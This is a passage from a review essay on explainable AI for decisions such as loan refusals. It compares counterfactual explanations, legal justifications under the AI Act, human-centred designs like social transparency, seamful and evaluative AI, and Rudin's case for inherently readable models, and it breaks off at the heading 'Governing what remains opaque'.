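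The main difficulty is choosing the right counterfactual, because many are true of any decision. The ones that help people contest a decision are rarely the ones that help them get a better result next time. Advice on recourse has to concern things people can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race, sex or age. Software that searches for the smallest change that would reverse a decision may report that a man named Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to object if being white would also have got him the job.

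Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination takes seven counterfactuals for three such characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

A counterfactual can also show that a generally reliable model is unsuited to one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have predicted a lower risk if he were not a vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern makes sense. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him reason to think he is an exception, if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine to see it.

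Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that checking the record is a better way to find mistakes in the data. If the imaginary bank tells the applicant only that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough, nothing draws her attention to the late payments. If the bank asked all applicants to confirm their data, she would have a chance to spot the mistake whichever explanation the bank chose.

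Huang and Grote also propose a similar remedy for the model itself, which is to let people try their own counterfactuals so that the organisation can't select the convenient ones. They would limit the number of tries, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since most people would not know which questions to ask, Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law, the subject and the outcomes of earlier challenges. Counterfactuals would then cost much more than their supporters hoped, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

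### Reasons in place of explanations

Górski thinks the law should demand a justification for a decision, which is different from the output of an explanation method. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain when she decided the case. A Polish court that relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

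He argues that explanation methods describe how a model reached its decision and were designed for developers. In research he cites, prospective users saw texts in which methods such as LIME and SHAP had highlighted the passages that mattered most to a model, and were unsure what to make of the highlighting. Lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy the letter of the law without helping the consumer. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) had earlier compared explanations for end users with the legal practice of giving reasons, and warned that such explanations could also be used to manipulate people.

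The imaginary bank might justify a refusal by stating that its records show two late payments, that it regards late payments as a sign that a customer may miss instalments, and that its lending policy requires a score of 2. The applicant could dispute any of these statements.

But a justification may give good reasons that aren't the real ones. Suppose she was refused because of a hidden deduction for everyone in her district. A letter citing late payments could still be clear, lawful and persuasive, and she would waste her time disputing it. The Court rules out such a letter by requiring companies to explain the procedure they *actually applied*. A justification therefore still depends on a faithful account of the model, which explanation methods are meant to provide. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the case file and the output of those methods. He recognises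 that it might invent things, and he is working on a layer of logical rules to support it.

Górski agrees with Freiesleben and colleagues that technical explanations are not enough, but they would add different things. Górski wants the bank to give arguments that a customer can respond to, while Freiesleben and colleagues want her to have evidence that the answer is right. The applicant with the mistaken record could use both, although she could win without the bank's arguments if she had her data and her bank statement. She would need those arguments if she accepted the data but thought the policy was unreasonable.

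### Ranking methods by legal requirement

Sovrano and colleagues take the opposite approach to Górski's and ask which existing methods come closest to satisfying the AI Act. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and decided which properties each article of the Act requires. For Article 86, they require an explanation to include all the inputs that matter and no others, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. They also give half weight to resistance to tampering. A method's overall score is its average for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Applying their formula to their scores gives these results for four of the methods.

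| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which generates counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP comes first because it gets full marks for faithfulness. Those marks are hard to reconcile with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which implies that SHAP values can be no better than a coin toss at showing how a model responds to a change in an input. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 for the two faithfulness properties, its overall score would have been 0.67, just behind anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that modest changes to the legal weights did not alter their rankings, but they did not report whether modest changes to the scores would. They used ChatGPT to draft the scores, then revised every one after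 reviewing the literature. They describe the results as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) looks for explanations that people can understand and contest, and favours methods that present a decision as a structure of arguments. It finds that explanations by example suit legal systems based on precedent, but do not make clear why an AI system reached its decision. Sovrano and colleagues reach a different result using other criteria, which do not include whether a person could use an explanation to contest a decision.

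Article 86 also requires information that none of the ten methods can provide, because they analyse only the model. A person can ask about "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". For a refused loan, that would include whether an officer reviewed the score, whether she was free to override it and how often she does.

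## How could explanations be redesigned around the people who use them?

A loan officer who may override the bank's formula has to decide when to do so, and two SHAP values of −1 don't help her much with that decision. She might find it more useful to know how colleagues handled similar refusals, when the formula tends to be wrong, or the evidence for and against each option. Researchers have designed explanations around each of these, and many of the designs come from Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their collaborators. When Ehsan and Riedl introduced human-centred explainable AI in 2020, they gave the example of a self-driving car, whose engineer and passenger may need different explanations.

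### What colleagues did with the same advice

Social transparency means showing users who did what with an AI system's earlier advice, when and why. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) drew up these four items with 21 people from eight technology companies. They then interviewed 29 people who used or developed AI systems, including eight salespeople, about an imaginary sales tool.

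Each interviewee played a seller pricing software for a client. The tool recommended $100 and listed the inputs behind that figure, such as costs and sales quotas. After naming a price, the interviewee saw how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, followed by three of their decisions with comments. In one, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer.

After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. The prices also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. The interviewees may have learned something useful about the client, or they may have copied the director. Nobody can tell which, because the researchers invented the sale and there was no correct price. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings formative, meaning they are a basis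 for further design and not an evaluation.

The interviews reveal more about why people hesitate to override an AI system. Most interviewees had to use such a system at work, and contesting its output often meant slow reports and reviews. A security analyst said that knowing one colleague had done something similar was enough to "act less scared". Others valued information that no model had, such as a client's internal projects. Sellers at SalesCorp had faced the same difficulties, and far more of them used the pricing tool Kuro once the company showed them their colleagues' decisions. This is the best evidence from a real workplace, but it comes from a single company.

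People can also feel safe making a bad decision because their colleagues made the same one. Interviewees worried about groupthink and about deferring to senior staff. If loan officers had often overridden refusals for people they knew, the record would make this look normal. Old records can mislead people after an update, because colleagues may have been overriding a fault that engineers have since fixed.

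### Where the system is likely to fail

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) proposes warning users about a system's seams, which are mismatches between what its designers assumed and how people use it. The paper compares this to a map of a building's Wi-Fi, which lets people avoid working where the signal is weak.

In their main example, an AI system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers, and the loan officer, Nadia, sees no reason to object in the list of inputs. Ahmed has four active loans. The limit was three when engineers last updated the system, but regulations have since raised it to five. If Nadia knew this, she could ask for a manual review.

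A project team looks for such seams in three steps:

1. The team imagines what could go wrong, such as officers relying on the system too much.
2. It asks what it could do to *cause* that failure, and goes through six stages of the system's life, from collecting data to maintenance. It writes down each seam as a difference between what designers expected and what happens in practice.
3. It decides which seams to show. A seam earns a place on the user's screen if it would help her act on the output, contest it, or adapt it to her own purposes.

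Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, including designers, data scientists and five loan officers, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. Only one participant already knew anything about seamful design. The participants wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 concerned the system's use after launch. One loan officer, for instance, pointed out that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict.

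The participants praised the process to the same researchers who had designed it and just guided them through it. Nobody checked how many of the 85 imagined seams existed in a real system, and no officer made decisions with the warnings displayed.

A bank that knows its loan limit is out of date should also correct the model instead of warning Nadia about it. The warning is useful while she waits for the correction, or when the bank can't make one, as when outside firms send conflicting reports. But the most dangerous mismatches may be ones nobody on the team has thought of.

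The third step also gives the bank another chance to choose what is convenient. *PatchLens* (2026) notes, in a discussion of seamful design, that concealing something is as much a design decision as revealing it. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a team with too many seams could rank them partly by how well they fit business goals. A bank could use such a ranking to hide a seam that pointed to discrimination.

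### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Social transparency and seamful design still show the user the AI's recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a framework called evaluative AI, in which the system need not recommend anything. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user decides which options to examine and when, and can ask for the evidence for and against an option or the evidence that favours it over another.

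Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the *weight of evidence*, a statistical measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. In its usual form, the weight of a fact *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log_2\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

The fraction compares how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. Suppose having two late payments is twice as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay. The weight of that fact for the hypothesis "she will repay" is log₂(½) = −1. Each positive point doubles the odds of the hypothesis, and each negative point halves them.

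In experiments, Le and colleagues compared this design with one that gave recommendations and another that gave only explanations. People made more accurate decisions with the evidence and relied less on the AI. But they also failed to follow the AI when it was right, known as under-reliance, slightly more often than with recommendations.

In a less encouraging experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evidence for and against did not improve decisions, and that everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide. Many participants read the evidence only superficially. The study suggests that future tests use better AI systems, other ways of presenting the evidence, and specialists making higher-stakes decisions.

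The two results may differ because removing the recommendation doesn't force anyone to think. If a screen lists four points in favour of an option and one against, a hurried user can count them and treat the total as a recommendation. Le and colleagues' participants used the evidence differently from how they used the other kinds of help, so the design can change how people work, but it is less clear when it does.

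The same approach can work with images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows users the evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer. The evidence consists of weighted concepts, which are features that a person can recognise.

### Three screens for one applicant

The applicant whom the imaginary bank refused earns 30,000 euros and has two late payments on record. Her score is 1, and she needs 2. Suppose the bank also offers small loans. The table shows what her loan officer might see under each design, with invented comments and figures.

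| Design | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Recommendation: refuse. Average score 3, income −1, late payments −1, her score 1 |
| Social transparency | Recommendation: refuse. Officers overrode 6 of the last 10 refusals at this score. Branch manager, March: "Approved. One late payment was the phone company's mistake. Customer is repaying." Loan officer, May: "Refused. No savings." |
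| Evaluative AI | No recommendation. Full loan: two late payments (−1.00) and income (−0.58) count against it. Small loan: income (+0.58) counts for it and late payments (−0.32) against it |

Now suppose one of the applicant's late payments was recorded by mistake. The SHAP chart includes late payments but gives the officer no reason to doubt the record. The manager's comment gives the officer a reason, and a call to the phone company could get the applicant her loan. But this depends on luck, because a colleague must have met the same problem before and written it down. A seamful warning that "phone companies can take three months to correct their records" would prompt the same call even if no colleague had recorded an earlier case.

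With evaluative AI, the officer might consider a small loan, an option the other two screens don't show. But the system calculates its weights from the mistaken record, so she might give a small loan to someone who qualifies for the full amount.

The weights for the full loan are also easy to misread, because both count against it. Suppose 17 of every 18 borrowers repay, so the odds of repayment start at 17 to 1. The late payments halve the odds, and her income reduces them by a third. If these two facts are independent among those who repay and among those who default, her odds are

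$$17\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac{17}{3}$$

This is a probability of 17/20, or 85%. She will probably repay even though every item of evidence on the screen is negative, so the officer needs to see the starting odds as well as the weights.

The comments carry a different risk. After reading the comment from May, the officer might start asking applicants about their savings and refuse those who have none. The bank has never adopted that rule, and nobody has tested whether it predicts default.

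### Deciding what to show, and to whom

A bank can't put everything on one screen, so a project team needs a way to find out what is missing. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap*, by Ehsan and colleagues, offers a framework for this. The team uses existing guidelines for AI and software design to set out what the technology can do and what people need. It then looks for where the two are closest and furthest apart, and decides where a change would help most.

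SalesCorp had introduced Kuro as a "virtual experienced peer", but its new sellers lacked the experience of their real peers. A chart of the gap shows this clearly and suggests social transparency as the remedy.

Ehsan and colleagues developed the framework from the sales case and the mental health prototype, then applied it to a third case in cybersecurity. The main weakness is that they both created the framework and judged how well it worked. They worked on the first two projects over two years, and a team that interviewed users for as long without the framework might have found the same problems. The framework also doesn't specify when a team has done enough, which is the kind of vagueness Jessica Hullman complains about.

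Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, offer a quicker procedure. A designer asks who needs an explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. For the first question, they distinguish four groups:

| Group | At the bank | Knowledge of lending | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers | Low | High | Find faults and improve the model |
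| Operators | Loan officers | High | Low | Use the output to make decisions |
| Validators | Auditors | Medium | Medium | Check fairness and legal compliance |
| Subjects | Applicants | Low | Low | Understand or contest a decision |

The designer decides *what* to explain by choosing between one decision and the model's overall behaviour, and between its outputs and its inner workings. She also considers her access to the model and the computing time available. She then decides *how* to explain it, using numbers, pictures, text or interactive tools. At each step, she asks whom the choice leaves out.

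These questions resemble Buchholz's questions about topic, stakeholder, goal and instrument, with more attention to cost and delivery. Asking them would prevent some obvious mistakes. Martens and colleagues, for example, describe a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of the top 100 inputs when she only needed to know that another $200 of income would have been enough.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a thought experiment and have no participants. In it, a clinician has to act on a hospital model's predictions of which patients with heart failure will return within 30 days. The procedure leads to a bar chart of SHAP values, which is close to where explainable AI started. In their own table, they recommend methods like SHAP for developers and validators, not for operators such as clinicians. They call the table a starting point and argue that good presentation can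 make SHAP accessible, but they don't test this. They do note that choosing the clinician as the audience leaves out the patient.

### Explaining a language model to someone who can question it

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) apply these ideas to large language models. In 2023, a teenage relative of Ehsan's asked whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework. To find out, Ehsan had it summarise a paper he had co-written on charting the sociotechnical gap. The summary was fluent but named the wrong authors. It also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which has only social and technical ones, and Ehsan nearly missed this error even though the work was his own.

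Companies often keep the inner workings of such models private, but publishing them would have done little for the teenager, who needed to know when to trust an answer. Researchers can sometimes find out what activates a single unit in a network, and Ehsan and Riedl ask how he could have used that to do his homework better.

Ehsan and Riedl suggest that software could break a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether an applicant qualifies for a small loan. The software could also prompt the model for the score a small loan requires and the applicant's score. The officer can look up both, and if the model gets either wrong, the officer has reason to doubt its main answer. Ehsan and Riedl cite earlier research in which such questions made people better at judging whether to trust an answer.

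Correct replies are weaker evidence than wrong ones, because a model can get both facts right and still combine them badly. The officer also has to check the replies against something other than the model, because in Jones and colleagues' experiments conversation alone made students more likely to accept wrong answers.

Social transparency doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, so a bank can attach colleagues' comments to a chatbot's answers as easily as to a credit score. But comments on a chatbot's answers are harder to reuse, because two officers rarely ask the same question in the same words, while the sellers in the interviews were all judging the same kind of recommendation. General warnings such as "it invents clause numbers" or "its copy of our lending policy is from last year" may carry over better. If a system retrieves documents and has the model write an answer from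 them, the bank can also show the officer those documents so she can read the policy herself.

Some researchers still try to show lay people the inside of a model. *PatchLens* adapts for them a technique in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values and observe how its output changes. But it also argues that what a designer should reveal depends on what the user is meant to do with the information, which is close to Ehsan and Riedl's test.

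### Surveillance and extra work

A record of who overrode the AI also documents employees' judgement. One security analyst in the social transparency interviews thought the comments would be extremely valuable for audits, but warned about organisations that "love to surveil people". An officer who expects an auditor to read her comments may write them to protect herself, which makes them less useful to her colleagues. The comments can also reveal one customer's finances to staff dealing with another.

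Removing names would help. The interviewees ranked what happened and why well above who and when. But some had wanted the names so that they could ask a colleague for more detail, and in a branch with five officers, everyone may recognise the author anyway. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) also recommends that colleagues help explain an AI system's behaviour, but only as far as the task requires and privacy allows.

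Writing the comments also takes time. An interviewee who designed software for cancer doctors said that it was hard to get feedback from them because they had so little time. If an officer makes 30 decisions a day and spends two minutes explaining each, she loses an hour. The bank could ask for comments only when she overrides the system, but the record would then contain only disagreements and make the system look worse than it is. Evaluative AI takes time as well, because the user has to read the evidence for several options.

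### Evidence from interviews

SHAP and heat maps have fallen short of expectations in many controlled experiments, but researchers have not yet tested most of the proposed replacements this way. The evidence for social transparency and seamful design comes mainly from discussions of invented scenarios with 72 people, and from the change at SalesCorp. Controlled experiments on evaluative AI have produced conflicting results.

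A fair comparison would give loan officers the same applications, including some where the system's recommendation is wrong, and randomly assign each officer one of the three screens. Researchers could then measure how often officers follow the system when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. For social transparency, the comments would have to come from officers who had used the system, because comments written by researchers could be unrealistically helpful.

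### Is the model still opaque?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that a faithful account of a complex model is too detailed for most people, while a simple one misrepresents the model. If they are right, redesigning the screen doesn't solve the central problem. This objection is strongest when the who-what-how procedure ends in a SHAP chart, because making the chart clearer doesn't remove any of SHAP's limits.

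Social transparency and seamful design avoid the dilemma because they don't describe the model's calculations. Nadia can learn that the loan limit is out of date without following any arithmetic. But some faults stay hidden. For example, if neither the developers nor the officers have noticed a deduction for one district, Nadia won't learn about it from any comment or warning.

Whether faithfulness is a concern for evaluative AI depends on where the evidence comes from. A bank can calculate the weights for late payments and income directly from its records, and anyone can check them by counting. If this evidence is good enough for its decisions, the bank may not need an opaque model, as Cynthia Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models suggests. A skin cancer tool needs a neural network to find the relevant features in a photograph, so we still have to ask whether the evidence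 it presents is faithful to what the network does.

None of these designs gives the applicant new power. In the lending scenario for *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues specify that the user is the loan officer, not the applicant. Ahmed benefits if Nadia sees the warning, has time to read it and is free to order a review. If her bank forbids her to question the system, his loan is still refused.

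## What could replace explanation?

Social transparency and evaluative AI help a loan officer work with a model she can't follow. Some researchers think she shouldn't have to, and would replace opaque models with ones that people can read. Others think she doesn't need to follow the model, and would have her rely on it because it has done well in tests or because experts and auditors vouch for it.

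### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known argument for replacing opaque models. She accepts that some high-stakes decision might need an opaque model, but says she has never come across such a decision in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

A bank has records of a limited number of past loans, and many different models may fit them about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that if the set of nearly equally good models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read.

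*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that such a set contains simpler models, but only under certain assumptions, and notes that it is generally hard to tell whether a particular dataset has one.

Data about people are a promising case for simple models. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events nobody can foresee, such as losing a job. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), this randomness pushes analysts towards simpler models, because complicated ones tend to fit the accidents in past data and then predict new cases badly. Among the simpler models, a larger share perform about equally well.

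The bank still has to find the readable model. One approach is to search a family of models, such as lists of if-then rules, for the model *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{size of } f$$

Here the size might be the number of rules, and λ is the amount of accuracy the bank would give up to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose a list of three rules gets 21% of past loans wrong and a list of ten gets 19% wrong. With λ = 0.01, the short list scores 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24 and the long one 0.19 + 0.10 = 0.29, so the bank would choose the short list. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.213 and 0.200, so the bank would choose the long one.

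Such searches can take a very long time, but a program called CORELS finished one in under a minute on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica called unfair and that uses more than 130 pieces of information.

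Short models are also less prone to clerical mistakes. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three answers, it is about 3%. Anyone who reads the three rules can also see that being a young man counts against a person, and can object.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because Rudin thinks COMPAS would itself be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest on credit data is closer to the bank's situation. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead, won a prize, and found no difference in performance between readable and opaque models.

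### Do readable models predict as well?

In later tests, readable models mostly perform nearly as well as other models on tables of data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven readable models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, and found no strict trade-off between performance and readability. The readable ones were additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up, as the imaginary bank's formula does, but with curves instead of straight lines.

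The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, has done especially well. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), it scored 0.8430 out of a possible 1, against 0.8440 for an opaque model called TabICL. It assessed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results on 24 real datasets, measured by AUC. In lending, AUC would be the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The explainable boosting machine averaged 0.9080, and LightGBM, an opaque model made of many decision trees, averaged 0.9094.

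*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that opaque models have no performance advantage in many domains. TabArena, a public ranking of models on 51 datasets, seems to contradict this, because opaque models lead it. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one competitor will beat another. Suppose an opaque model's rating is 240 points higher than a readable model's. The share of comparisons that the opaque model should win is then

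$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-240/400}}\approx 0.80$$

The two sets of results are compatible because Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size. A model that is better by a thousandth on four of five datasets would get the same rating as one that is far better on the same four.

How much a small loss of accuracy matters depends on how many decisions the bank makes and what it gets in return. If a readable model's error rate were 0.1 percentage points higher than an opaque one's, a bank with a million applications would make 1,000 more wrong decisions. But reading the model may help staff find faults that do far more harm. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

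Opaque models have also improved. Rudin wrote in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that complex neural networks had made no dent in many problems with noisy data "because they can't". Since then, tabular foundation models have moved to the top of the rankings. These large networks are trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, then make predictions for a new table from the examples in it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and two such models had the best average results. Their advantage was largest where there were few past loans or few defaults. The newest tabular foundation model, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters and ranks first on TabArena.

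These results count against Rudin's "can't", but they are consistent with her weaker claim that a readable model is often good enough. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several credit studies in which readable models were only slightly less accurate.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently the best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which method would perform best. A bank would therefore have to find out which works best on its own data. Methods designed to produce compact models took significantly longer to train.

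Readability is also a matter of degree. Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, but an explainable boosting machine with 200 inputs has at least 200 curves. The two more compact models in the test on 24 datasets were less accurate. The experiment on New York apartment prices showed that people can miss a model's mistakes even when its formula is short.

### Images and language

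Simple models cannot compete with complex networks on photographs or ordinary text, as Rudin accepts. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of important pixels would not make an image model readable.

For images, Rudin suggests building the network with steps that people can follow. One design classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head resembles one sparrow's head and its throat another's. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

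A birdwatcher can check whether the two heads look alike, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, and the design doesn't show how that measure works. She may not know whether the network matched the stripes on the head or the blurred leaves behind it.

### Should the law require a readable model?

Rudin proposes two possible policies for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban deploying an opaque model if a readable one performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. She thinks companies need such pressure because they can sell a secret model but would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

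The milder rule fits the evidence better, because the gap varies from one dataset to another, but it has a loophole. A bank that preferred its neural network could train a poor readable model, report the large gap and keep using the network. Someone outside the bank would need access to the data to check whether a better readable model existed.

### Trusting a model because it works

Alex John London has argued that a demand for explainable systems could harm patients, and he thinks medicine already shows how to manage without explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they had evidence that it worked.

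In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this idea a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, even if she cannot follow the process. The evidence for its reliability includes tests of the software against known answers, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the system's past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

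A system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, but it does not determine what she should do. For example, a system may correctly predict that an operation would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may still reasonably refuse it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explainability should not be a condition for using AI in clinics. They accept that explanation methods can help developers examine a system, but doubt that these methods can justify a decision about one patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted region on a scan tends to assume that the model used whatever she would have found important there. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to ensure that a system is safe. Afroogh and colleagues credit them with another drug comparison,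 to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for AI. Before approving a drug, regulators usually want trials that compare patients who receive it with patients who do not. Most AI systems face the easier test of giving the right answers for past cases. The experiments on overreliance showed that accuracy on such a test is a poor predictor of how well a busy doctor will do with the system.

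### What the tests must cover

Unlike a drug, which remains the same substance in another hospital, a model may depend on details of the hospital where it was trained. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images to show the type of equipment. It could do well in any test using images from the same machines and fail when a hospital bought new ones. Afroogh and colleagues mention systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow. Rudin thinks that either a readable model or a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network's mistake, so explanations are useful while developers are still testing, even in an accuracy-first approach.

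Tests therefore need data from places and periods that the model has not seen. The original TabArena leaves out datasets where conditions change over time or between groups. A newer benchmark includes them, with tasks such as making predictions for a new country or hospital. Prior Labs reports that earlier tabular foundation models fell behind carefully tuned conventional models on such tasks. Its new model narrows the gap, but tuned neural networks still do best when the benchmark includes its largest tables. A bank that tested models on a random sample of old applications could choose the wrong one for next year's applicants.

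An overall accuracy figure can also fall without any change in the model. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the bank's AI was right for 95% of the 60 ordinary applicants and 32.5% of the 40 unusual ones, or 70% overall. Suppose a recession leaves many more people with irregular incomes, so that 70 of the next 100 applicants are unusual. The AI's overall accuracy will then fall to about 51% (28.5 + 22.75 correct out of 100). Separate figures for the two groups would have shown the bank this risk in advance, and continued monitoring would show when the mix had changed.

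The bank should also check whether the model's probabilities are accurate. When the model gives applicants a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of them should repay. An officer could then look more closely at the cases where the model is less sure.

Baesens and colleagues list the lack of feedback on refused loans among the field's known challenges, and it also limits what a bank can test. The bank could approve a small random share of the people its model rejects and see whether they repay, but this would lead to more defaults.

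Even perfect testing would not show whether a model's decision about a particular person was right. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in 20, and the test results do not identify which one. Knowing that the bank's model is reliable does not help the applicant whose record wrongly shows a second late payment, because she needs evidence about her own case to overturn the refusal.

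### Experts in place of explanations

Afroogh and colleagues base a research programme on this distinction between relying on a system and understanding it. The programme's four parts serve different people.

- **Interactive AI** gives experts in the relevant field the job of checking AI systems. They would help design the training data, set standard tests, certify performance under stated conditions and keep records of how accurate the predictions turn out to be. Members of the public would rely on the system because they trust the experts, as patients rely on a pharmacist.
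- **AI epistemology** would work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge. Researchers would need to decide what evidence it requires, how to try to refute it and how other scientists should review it.
- **User-sensible AI** fits systems to particular communities, usually with a professional in between. A specialist in child development might turn a system's findings into advice suited to a child's age.
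- **Model-centred interpretability** keeps methods such as SHAP and LIME for developers, who can use them to find faults and steer a model's behaviour. Developers would no longer present the results to the public as reasons for a decision.

The programme looks like a complete departure from explainable AI partly because Afroogh and colleagues define that field narrowly. They count only post-hoc explanations of opaque models, offered mainly to win users' trust, and exclude inherently interpretable models. They also define these explanations as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Some of their conclusion therefore follows from their definition, although they also cite many experiments.

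If explainable AI is defined more broadly, their programme keeps much of it under other names. They include Miller's evaluative AI as a form of interactive AI, and user-sensible AI still involves communication suited to the listener. Their objection is to giving the public a simplified account of an opaque model as a reason to trust the model.

An expert could certify the system as a whole or check every output. Certification is based on average performance, which may not hold for a particular applicant. An expert who checks every output may just accept what the AI recommends, as many clinicians did with Jabbour's biased models. Afroogh and colleagues suggest forcing her to stop and ask why the recommendation might be wrong. She could also reach her own decision before seeing the AI's, but then the bank would save little time by using the AI.

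Certification also moves the question of trust from the model to the certifier. That can be an improvement, because a certifier has data, time and legal powers that a loan applicant lacks. But if banks choose and pay their certifiers, strict certifiers will lose business. Rudin compares companies that sell opaque models to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, the people who profited from a judgement did not bear the consequences when it was wrong.

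Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests could capture expert panels, that experts bring the biases of their disciplines, and that some people would have no access to certified advice. They recommend diverse and transparent panels with ways for the public to take part. They do not say how someone could challenge a certified system's decision about them, even though their definition of explainable AI includes helping people contest incorrect decisions.

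### Governing what remains opaque

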